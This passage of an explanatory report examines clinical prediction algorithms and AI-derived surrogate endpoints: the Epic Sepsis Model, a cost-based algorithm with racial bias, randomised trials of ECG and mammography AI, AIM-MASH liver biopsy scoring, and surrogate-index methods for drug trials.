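The study also found that only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7 percent) had been flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. In the worked example, the equivalent figure is 200 of 500 (40 percent). If Michigan's clinicians had acted on 40 percent of those 183 flags, and treatment worked as well as in the example, the model would have averted about 0.8 deaths per 10,000 stays, a quarter of the example's invented figure.

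The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Both points are true, and the definition affects the result, but the model did little better elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Outside results don't always fall this far below Epic's figures. For its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, the pooled AUC was 0.79 and the company's own figure was 0.80.

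The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it used their antibiotic orders as one of its inputs.

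Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79 percent | 16 percent |
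| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20 percent | 5 percent |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all stays, so an alert that came before doctors suspected anything was about as informative as picking a patient at random. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of the fall in AUC is unavoidable, because any model has less data early in a stay. A blood test is also weak evidence that a doctor has recognised sepsis, but when Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as recognition, the AUC was still just 0.55.

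The Epic sepsis score rose when patients had sepsis, but largely because their doctors had already noticed, so showing it to those doctors added little. HDL cholesterol failed in a similar way, because it is associated with health but does not cause it. The problem with the sepsis score was much the same in emergency departments, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes.

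### Its regulatory status and its successor

The FDA did not review the Epic Sepsis Model before hospitals adopted it. The agency first authorised a sepsis tool in 2024, six years after Epic released its model. MedTech Dive reports that this tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, took the De Novo route. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database shows that the agency cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. MedCity News (2026) calls this the first clearance of an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis. Epic's model also does this, so it can't have been cleared before then.

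Sepsis alarms count as devices, so no legal exemption explains this. Hospitals used such tools as general decision-support software. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the model in their criticism of the FDA's clearance process, but the model never went through that process. Stricter 510(k) standards would have made no difference unless the FDA had also required Epic to apply for clearance.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Unlike the first version, it was also accurate before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Its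 correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians.

Most of its alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. Those patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42 percent of the total.

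By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not aim to test whether either version reduces deaths.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Sometimes an algorithm accurately predicts the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* describes the best-known case. Ziad Obermeyer, one of the three researchers behind the 2019 proposal in *Science*, published the paper later that year with Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan.

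American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to people with complicated illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. The reasoning was that sick people cost more, which is true at the individual level.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with scores high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their costs were about $1,800 a year lower. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Without this disparity, the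 Black share of the patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 18 to 47 percent.

Retraining the algorithm showed that the choice of target had caused most of the problem. The researchers trained one version to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group in the first version and 27 percent in the second. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost and health, which cut the disparity in illness by 84 percent.

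Among the drug failures, the closest match is haemoglobin in sickle cell disease, which tracks only one of the ways the disease does harm. Cost similarly reflects only the illness that doctors treat. The error also differed between groups, as in the surrogate paradox, where a marker is worth more in some patients than in others. Neither an overall accuracy figure nor separate figures for Black and white patients would have revealed this difference if they measured how well the algorithm predicted cost.

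The study did not follow the patients whom the algorithm passed over. How much they lost depends on how much the extra help would have improved their health, which is a separate question.

### Whether clinicians act on the flag

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. The essay is not a careful source, since it also misreports Kamran and colleagues' AUCs as the percentage of high-risk patients the model identified. But a low figure is plausible when seven out of eight alerts are false.

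Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, either with the large language model GPT-4 or with their usual resources only. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is far weaker than current systems, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment is still good evidence that using an accurate system doesn't automatically make a person more accurate.

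Epic's first sepsis model, by contrast, had poor accuracy but seems to have helped patients in one trial because someone was ready to act on its alerts. In an emergency department in Cleveland, researchers randomised 598 patients to ordinary sepsis care or to care in which the model's alerts went to the doctor and to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (24.1 compared with 22.5). ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) presented the result as support for the algorithm. It is at least as much support for involving a pharmacist, because the trial did not test the two separately. A trial of this size at one hospital is also far from conclusive.

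RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, changed the response on a much larger scale. Epic's Deterioration Index was already calculating scores there every 15 minutes. In 11 hospitals, a score above 60 began sending an alert directly to the phones of the rapid response team, clinicians who go to the bedside of patients in trouble. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the teams evaluated 37.5 percent of these high-risk patients, up from 25.3 percent, and that the patients' in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent.

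Pennic writes that the alerts drove the fall in deaths, but the study compared patients before and after the change, without randomising them. The effect is also suspiciously large. The share of patients evaluated rose by 12.2 percentage points and the share who died fell by 4.5 points. If the extra evaluations explained the whole difference, they would have prevented one death for every 2.7 additional patients evaluated, and very few treatments work that well. The teams may also have reached other patients sooner, which would account for some of the benefit. The rest probably came from differences between the patients in the two periods or from other improvements in care over those years.

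The same caution applies to TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University that Mirugwe presents as a success. Mirugwe calls the main study a trial, but it did not randomise patients. The researchers compared patients whose clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Clinicians who respond quickly may work on better-staffed wards, or have patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. The study shows an individual-level association between prompt responses and survival.

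Ignored alerts have no real counterpart among the drug failures. A drug's surrogate is measured after patients have taken the drug or skipped it, so missed doses affect the result. A patient who skips blood pressure pills, for example, does not have lower blood pressure. Hospitals calculate an algorithm's accuracy before anyone has responded to its alerts, so the figure is the same whether staff act on all of them or none.

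### Predictions that change the outcome

Once clinicians respond to an algorithm, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without it. This can make the algorithm look either better or worse than it is.

An algorithm can look more accurate than it is if doctors' responses to its alerts help determine which patients are recorded as having the disease. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. In the worked example, suppose that 100 of the 950 false alarms lead doctors to order a culture and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The records will then show 600 cases of sepsis, of which the algorithm flagged 500. Its sensitivity will appear to be 83 percent instead of 80, and 37 percent of its alerts will appear correct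 instead of 30.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that the rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change after the new model arrived. However, those sites had already been using the first version, so the older rates may also have included such cases. The comparison between the versions has a related weakness. Only the new model sent alerts during the study, while the old one ran silently, so only the new model could prompt the orders that count towards a diagnosis. This may explain some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap was large.

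An algorithm can also look worse because it works. Suppose 125 patients are going to deteriorate, and an algorithm flags 100 of them along with 100 patients who are not. Staff respond to the flags and prevent 40 of the deteriorations:

| | If nobody responds | If staff prevent 40 deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 125 | 85 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 percent | 71 percent |
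| Flags that appear correct | 50 percent | 30 percent |

An auditor reading these records would conclude that the algorithm had got worse, even though it had spared 40 patients. If the developer then retrained it on the same records, it would rate similar patients as fairly safe and might stop flagging them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It learned from ordinary care that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive.

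An algorithm's accuracy can change because people use it, and a hospital can't tell from its records how large that effect is. The markers used in drug trials are only partly comparable. Doctors also act on a patient's marker, such as cancer that remains at surgery, but treating people for high blood pressure does not make the blood pressure cuff less accurate.

One remedy is to run the algorithm silently and compare its predictions with what happens. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The other remedy is to send alerts for a random subset of patients, which also shows whether the alerts help.

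### Randomised trials that measured care or outcomes

Few companies have run such trials (only three cleared devices had a registered trial with a patient-centred main outcome), but universities and health services have run others.

Several trials measured only whether care changed. In one with 43,234 patients, software read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted doctors to a type of heart attack in which an artery is completely blocked. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, emergency patients waited a median of 82 minutes to have the artery reopened, compared with 96 minutes without the software. Faster reopening saves lives in this condition, so the time to reopening is a good surrogate, but the benefit to these patients was probably too small for the trial to detect.

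The link between a flag and a diagnosis is easiest to study in patients with a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors can't see this directly on an ECG, but software can estimate it from one, and an ultrasound scan of the heart (an echocardiogram) can confirm it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports a trial of 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients in which doctors who had the software diagnosed the condition in 2.1 percent of patients, compared with 1.6 percent for doctors without it. Doctors with the software did not order significantly more echocardiograms overall, so it seems to have helped them choose the right patients to scan.

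A later trial tested a similar approach in hospital inpatients and followed them for deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3 percent died with the software and 4.5 percent without it, a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). Almost the same share had an echocardiogram, 17.1 and 17.3 percent, so the software could have helped only by changing which patients had the scan or what doctors did afterwards. The result does not rule out a benefit, because deaths were a secondary outcome counted over 30 days, and drugs for a weak heart take longer to show most of their benefit. The interval also includes a reduction of up to 16 percent in the hazard of death.

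A different ECG algorithm did reduce deaths. It predicted which patients were likely to die, and sent the doctor in charge a report and a warning about those at high risk. Researchers randomised 15,965 patients, treated by 39 doctors, to have the warnings switched on or off. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the warning group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group, or about 56 fewer deaths among some 8,000 patients. The reduction was mainly in patients the algorithm had classed as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the warnings caused it.

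This is the strongest evidence that an algorithm can improve survival, but it has limits. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the software, according to the review of cardiovascular trials. The same doctors treated both groups, so they may have become more alert to warning signs in patients without warnings, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

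The algorithm gave doctors no diagnosis or recommended action, so it seemed weak by the 2019 proposal's standard on specified interventions. The low ejection fraction algorithm points to a specific scan and to proven drugs, but its trial found no effect on deaths. Two trials are too few to discredit that standard, but they show how hard it is to predict from an algorithm's design whether patients will live longer.

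### Mammography and the MASAI trial

The largest randomised trial of medical AI is MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

The researchers published three main analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first as a safety check covering 80,033 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those reading in the usual way, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). With all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29 percent increase. The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent without significantly increasing false positives.

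Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help more women, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. Detecting these is overdiagnosis, and the treatment that follows can include removing a breast. The third analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than the cancers that screening finds. A programme that catches dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer interval cancers.

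The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists, and it did, but it did not show that AI was better at preventing interval cancers.

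*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, is more enthusiastic. It argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit and not overdiagnosis. But small cancers that have not spread are what a programme would find in either case. It also cites the rise in sensitivity, from about 74 to 80.5 percent. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

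With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74 percent

Any extra cancer that screening finds raises sensitivity, whether or not the cancer was dangerous. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78 percent. The radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 were either cancers that the next screening would have caught, which might still be worth finding sooner, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

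*The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites 40 randomised trials in which software that points out polyps during colonoscopy raised the number detected by more than 20 percent. Removing polyps prevents bowel cancer, but the benefit of finding more depends on how many of the additional polyps would have become cancers.

In both cases the closest parallel among drug failures is haemoglobin in kidney disease, where doctors raised a marker beyond the range in which trials had shown a benefit. Mammography trials showed that women live longer when radiologists find the cancers they can see unaided. Those trials don't establish how much women gain from finding cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss.

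The next round of screening in Sweden could help answer this. If the women in the AI group then have fewer cancers than the control group, most of the extra cancers in the AI group were real ones that AI found early. If the two groups have about the same number, many of the extra ones were probably harmless.

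## Algorithm outputs used as surrogate endpoints in drug trials

Regulators already apply their rules for surrogates to algorithms that measure a drug's effect rather than guide care. In these trials, software analyses biopsies or heart tracings from patients given the drug, and its output is the endpoint. Ignored alerts don't matter because nobody has to act on the output. As with any surrogate, the question is whether a drug's effect on the measure predicts a benefit to patients.

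Some of this software automates a reading that regulators already accept from pathologists. Other software produces a new quantity, such as a patient's predicted risk of heart failure, which has no track record as an endpoint and needs much stronger evidence.

### Scoring liver biopsies with AIM-MASH

In MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis, cancer or death. These harms take years to appear, so companies testing MASH drugs compare liver biopsies from before and after treatment. Pathologists score each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen and damaged cells, called ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4). The FDA considers improvements in these scores reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, and granted resmetirom accelerated approval on that evidence.

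Pathologists often disagree about the scores, which makes drugs look weaker than they are. Suppose MASH resolves in 30 percent of patients on a drug and 15 percent on a placebo. With perfect readings, a trial would need about 120 patients in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the pathologist recognises only 70 percent of true resolutions and wrongly reports resolution in 20 percent of the other patients, the measured resolution rates will be 35 percent and 27.5 percent, and the trial will need about 600 patients in each arm for the same chance.

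AIM-MASH, software made by the Boston company PathAI, scores the biopsies. Regulators call it AIM-NASH, after the disease's old name. One neural network marks the fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue on scanned slides, and another converts the pattern into the four scores. PathAI trained the scoring network on scores from 10 expert pathologists.

In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025) tested the software on 1,481 biopsies from four completed drug trials. PathAI employees made up more than half of the research team. For the reference score, two expert pathologists read each biopsy and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured how well other pathologists matched this consensus with and without the software. They used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for agreement no better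 than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Feature | Two pathologists give the same score | Software gives the same score when another laboratory scans the slide | Kappa with consensus, pathologist alone | Kappa with consensus, pathologist with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70 percent | 86 percent | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 45 percent | 85 percent | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 56 percent | 91 percent | 0.41 | 0.56 |
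| Scarring | 62 percent | 87 percent | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The software was more consistent than the pathologists on every feature, and it brought them closer to the consensus on the two features they find hardest. It did not help with scarring, an important predictor of patients' long-term outcomes.

A kappa of 0.42 for inflammation is still low, but the experts' consensus is not very reliable either. Two separate panels of pathologists had a kappa of only 0.44 with each other for inflammation. One pathologist with the software did about as well as a second panel on inflammation and ballooning. The second panel did somewhat better on fat (0.75 against 0.68) and scarring (0.72 against 0.65), though the gap was within the margin the researchers had allowed.

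The pathologists had limited influence over the assisted scores. To keep individual bias out, the researchers let them change a score only if they disagreed with the software by at least two points, and a second pathologist then had to review the case. But MASH trials typically count a patient as improved if scarring falls by a single stage, so a one-stage error by the software could change whether a patient counted as improved, and the pathologist could not correct it. As expected under these rules, the assisted scores matched the consensus almost exactly as well as the software's scores alone did.

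Researchers have also used the software to rescore older trials. In the large trial of resmetirom, it found about the same share of patients improving as the pathologists had. In a smaller trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, it found a statistically significant benefit where the pathologist had found none. That could be because the drug works and the software scores more consistently, or because the software responded to some harmless change in the tissue. Only the patients' later health could show which explanation is right. Pulaski and colleagues accept that a drug with a new mechanism might be difficult for the software to score.

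### What the regulators accepted

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified AIM-MASH in February 2025 and the FDA did so in December, which allows any company to use it in MASH trials without arguing the case again. The context of use in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) is narrow:

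- The software assists a single central pathologist, who must accept or reject each score.
- Companies can use it in mid-stage and late-stage trials, both to select patients and to judge whether a drug worked.
- The laboratory must scan the slides with one particular model of scanner.

Neither agency qualified the tool for diagnosing patients in ordinary care, though the European Medicines Agency's headline, *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease*, could give that impression.

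The EMA's decision covers only the current, locked version of the software. A major change, such as retraining on a large amount of new data, may require a new qualification. The agency has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a company must document even minor changes when it applies for approval of a drug it tested with the software.

According to the FDA (2025), pathologists using AIM-MASH agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. That is enough to justify using the software to help pathologists score biopsies. Neither agency needed evidence about patients' survival, because the endpoint had not changed. If biopsy scores poorly predict whether a drug prevents liver failure, scores produced with AIM-MASH will predict it equally poorly, though they will be more consistent.

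Besides automating the pathologists' staging, the software can produce continuous scores, which can register a change in scarring smaller than a whole stage, according to *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the report of its development. These scores strongly predicted which patients with advanced scarring would get worse, but that individual-level association doesn't show that a drug's effect on the scores predicts a benefit. Because the scores are a new measure, their makers can't rely on the record of the pathologists' stages to show this either.

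### A predicted risk as the endpoint

In 2026 Ziad Obermeyer, who had co-written the 2019 proposal, and the health economist Katherine Baicker suggested using a model to create the surrogate. As Shaywitz (2026) describes their reasoning in *AI in Practice*, researchers usually choose a surrogate based on a theory of how a disease does harm, and such theories are often wrong. Baicker and Obermeyer would instead train a model on data that hospitals already collect, such as ECGs, scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes, to predict a long-term outcome. The predicted probability, which they call a surrogate index, would be the trial's endpoint.

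The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the name and the basic method in 2019. Researchers first train the model on past patients whose outcomes they know. They then run a randomised trial, measure the patients after a few months, and use the model to predict each patient's outcome. If the average predicted risk of death is 11 percent in the treated arm and 14 percent in the control arm, they estimate that the drug cuts the risk by 3 percentage points.

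This avoids choosing a marker because of a mistaken theory, but it does not solve the problem that made torcetrapib fail. The drug harmed patients by a route the marker did not reflect, and a model trained on data from patients who never took the drug has no information about such a route.

The index is also hard to turn into an endpoint that a regulator would accept. The version by Athey and colleagues uses patients' characteristics from before the trial, such as age, as well as measurements taken during it. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that regulators generally don't accept this, because a drug can't change a patient's age and because companies could use such characteristics to manipulate the result.

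But leaving age out causes a different error. Older people have different ECGs and more heart failure, so a model without age will treat the ECG features of old age as if they caused the disease. A drug that changed those features would then seem to prevent heart failure even if it didn't. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a formula that uses only measurements taken after treatment, chosen so that the treatment's effect on the formula's result matches its estimated effect on the outcome in each type of patient. They also show that no such formula will be fully reliable if the drug affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the measurements.

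Obermeyer and Gossen, in *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, give an example of what an index could look like. Their model, trained on ECGs and death certificates from a region of Sweden, identified a small group whose rate of sudden death was 6.1 percent a year. They applied it to the ECGs of patients who began taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Changes in predicted risk were almost uncorrelated with changes in weight (−0.055), and they concluded that the drugs reduce sudden deaths by some mechanism other than weight loss. However, they had found a change only in predicted risk, and a drug can alter an ECG without altering the risk of sudden death. Both are executives of Dandelion Health, which has an interest in such uses of hospital data.

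Obermeyer and Gossen also propose using models to recruit high-risk patients so that trials can be smaller. This needs much less evidence, because the trial still counts deaths and the model only has to predict who is likely to die.

Shaywitz, who has worked in drug development, thinks a company could first use an index to decide which of its own drugs to keep testing, and the FDA might later accept the index provisionally. He calls the approach promising but unproven. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a Harvard commentary, is firmer, arguing that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

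### Comparing predictions before and after treatment

Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, developed a version that needs no control group. They train a model on untreated patients to predict, for example, the risk of heart failure from an ECG. They then apply it to ECGs taken before and after patients started a drug.

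Both predictions must refer to the same date. If the two ECGs are two years apart and the researchers want to know the risk five years after the second one, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first ECG and five years ahead from the second. The first prediction estimates what would have happened without the drug, and the second what will happen with it. The estimated effect is the average difference:

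effect = average of [predicted risk from the ECG after treatment − predicted risk from the ECG before treatment]

If the model overestimates risk by the same amount both times, the errors cancel. Otherwise, the estimate is correct only for a perfect model, and only under six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the ECG model | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The treatment is one well-defined thing, so the researchers have not mixed versions with different effects | No |
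| Positivity | Any ECG found among the treated patients could also have appeared in the training data | Yes, by comparing the two sets of ECGs |
| Markov covariate sufficiency | Once the model has a patient's latest ECG, earlier ones add nothing | Yes, by adding an earlier ECG and checking whether predictions improve |
| Counterfactual baseline sufficiency | The ECG from before treatment predicts the untreated outcome as well as a later untreated ECG would | Yes, by adding a later ECG from untreated patients |
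| Comparability | Without treatment, people with the same ECG have the same risk in the training data and in the treated group | No |
| Statistical surrogacy | After treatment, a patient has the same risk as an untreated patient with the same ECG | No |

Some of the testable assumptions will fail for particular diseases. For example, one form of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, comes and goes, so an abnormal ECG from last month is still relevant even if today's is normal.

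Comparability could fail if the model was trained on general hospital patients and the researchers applied it to people with cancer, whose hearts may be at greater risk than their ECGs suggest. Surrogacy is essentially Prentice's fourth condition, that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. Researchers can't check it without outcomes from treated patients, and the method is meant for cases where those outcomes are unavailable.

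Without a control group, the method also cannot separate the effects of two drugs started at the same time, and it attributes the combined change in patients' ECGs to the drug under study.

### An accurate model that misses a drug's effect

Suppose an ECG model predicts heart failure very accurately in untreated patients, because their heart failure nearly always follows damage that disturbs the heart's electrical signal. A new diabetes drug does not change that signal but makes the kidneys retain salt and water, which overloads the heart. The ECGs look the same before and after treatment, so the model predicts a 13 percent risk both times and the estimated effect is zero. But 18 percent of the treated patients develop heart failure, compared with 12 percent without the drug. The model's accuracy in untreated patients did not reveal this error, because none of them had been harmed in this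 way.

Dean and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. Two hidden factors contributed equally to the outcome, and the treatment changed only one. They compared models whose measurements captured one factor perfectly and the other poorly. The true effect, calculated from their formulas, was about 0.66.

| What the measurements captured well | Accuracy in untreated patients (R²) | Estimated effect |
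|---|---|---|
| The factor that the treatment changed | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| The other factor | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The two models were almost equally accurate, but one detected nearly the whole effect and the other about a fifth of it. More accurate models missed less of the effect, but even one with an R² of 0.81 missed a third of it when its measurements captured the treated factor imperfectly.

### Correcting the bias with observed outcomes

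Researchers can repair the estimate if they know what happened to some of the treated patients. They compare the model's predictions with the real outcomes in that group, do the same for a separate group of untreated patients whom they did not use for training, and adjust for both errors:

corrected effect = predicted effect + error in treated patients − error in untreated patients

Here "error" is the actual risk minus the predicted risk. For the diabetes drug, the figures are:

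| Group | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients with known outcomes | 13 percent | 18 percent | +5 |
| Untreated patients | 13 percent | 12 percent | −1 |

The corrected effect is 0 + 5 − (−1) = 6 points, which is the true increase in risk. The correction works even if surrogacy fails, but the other five assumptions must still hold. The result is also uncertain when the group is small. If the researchers know the outcomes of only 200 treated patients, the 18 percent figure alone has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

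The predictions still reduce this uncertainty. In the simulation with the model whose predictions showed a fifth of the effect, the researchers knew the outcomes of 5 percent of the treated patients. Adding the corrected predictions narrowed the confidence interval about as much as doubling the number of known outcomes would have.

The correction reduces the number of patients whose outcomes must be known, but it doesn't save much time. Researchers still have to wait to see which of those patients develop heart failure, and for a new drug that could take as long as an ordinary trial. The method suits drugs that have been on the market for years, for which hospitals have many ECGs and a smaller number of recorded outcomes. Dean and colleagues see searching for side effects as a natural use.

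Researchers tested this approach on anthracyclines and trastuzumab, two breast cancer treatments known to cause heart failure, using 491,090 ECGs from the University of California, San Francisco. Anthracyclines damage the heart's structure, and the damage is mostly permanent. Trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway in heart cells, and doctors think the harm is reversible. The ECG model had an average AUC of 0.85 over 15 years. The researchers applied it to 644 patients who had taken anthracyclines and 195 who had taken trastuzumab.

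The checks supported the testable assumptions. The treated patients' ECGs resembled those in the training data, and adding an earlier or a later ECG changed the AUC by less than 0.02. Yet the uncorrected estimate was worse for trastuzumab than for anthracyclines, probably because trastuzumab's damage shows up less clearly on an ECG. Passing the checks therefore did not show that the model would work for both drugs.

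After a correction that used the outcomes of half the patients, the estimates for both drugs agreed with a conventional analysis that compared these patients with others who had received different treatments. This agreement is only moderately good evidence because the conventional analysis was not a randomised trial. The trastuzumab group was also small.

A model is more trustworthy when the drug's effect is electrical. Some drugs block hERG, a channel that heart cells use to reset between beats, and this can cause dangerous arrhythmias. Obermeyer and Gossen describe a model that estimates the blockage from an ECG. They checked it against a randomised trial in which 22 volunteers each took four drugs and a placebo, and its estimates followed the amount of drug in the blood. This is good evidence that the model measures what the drug does to the heart's signal, but not that it predicts how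 many patients will die.

Researchers could also test a predicted risk as they test other surrogates, by comparing drugs' effects on the score with their effects on the outcome across many trials. Stored data could make this cheaper than it was for blood pressure or cholesterol. If finished trials kept their patients' ECGs, researchers could run a new model on the old tracings and compare each drug's effect on the score with its effect on the deaths already recorded. Even a strong association would apply mainly to the kinds of drug in those trials.

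### Common faults in digitally derived endpoints

Software also produces endpoints from wearable sensors, such as daily step counts, which the FDA calls digitally derived endpoints. Some directly measure how a patient functions and others are biomarkers, but reviewers see the same faults in both. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*, reports what the FDA statistician Cynthia Fisher told a public meeting that August.

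One of the most common faults is that companies validate the algorithm in the wrong people, often healthy volunteers. A step counter that works for a healthy adult may miss the short, shuffling steps of someone with Parkinson's disease. Such errors can bias a trial in ways that are very hard to detect or correct afterwards. Fisher said that a company must repeat the validation in the population it is studying. PathAI, by contrast, tested AIM-MASH on biopsies from MASH trials.

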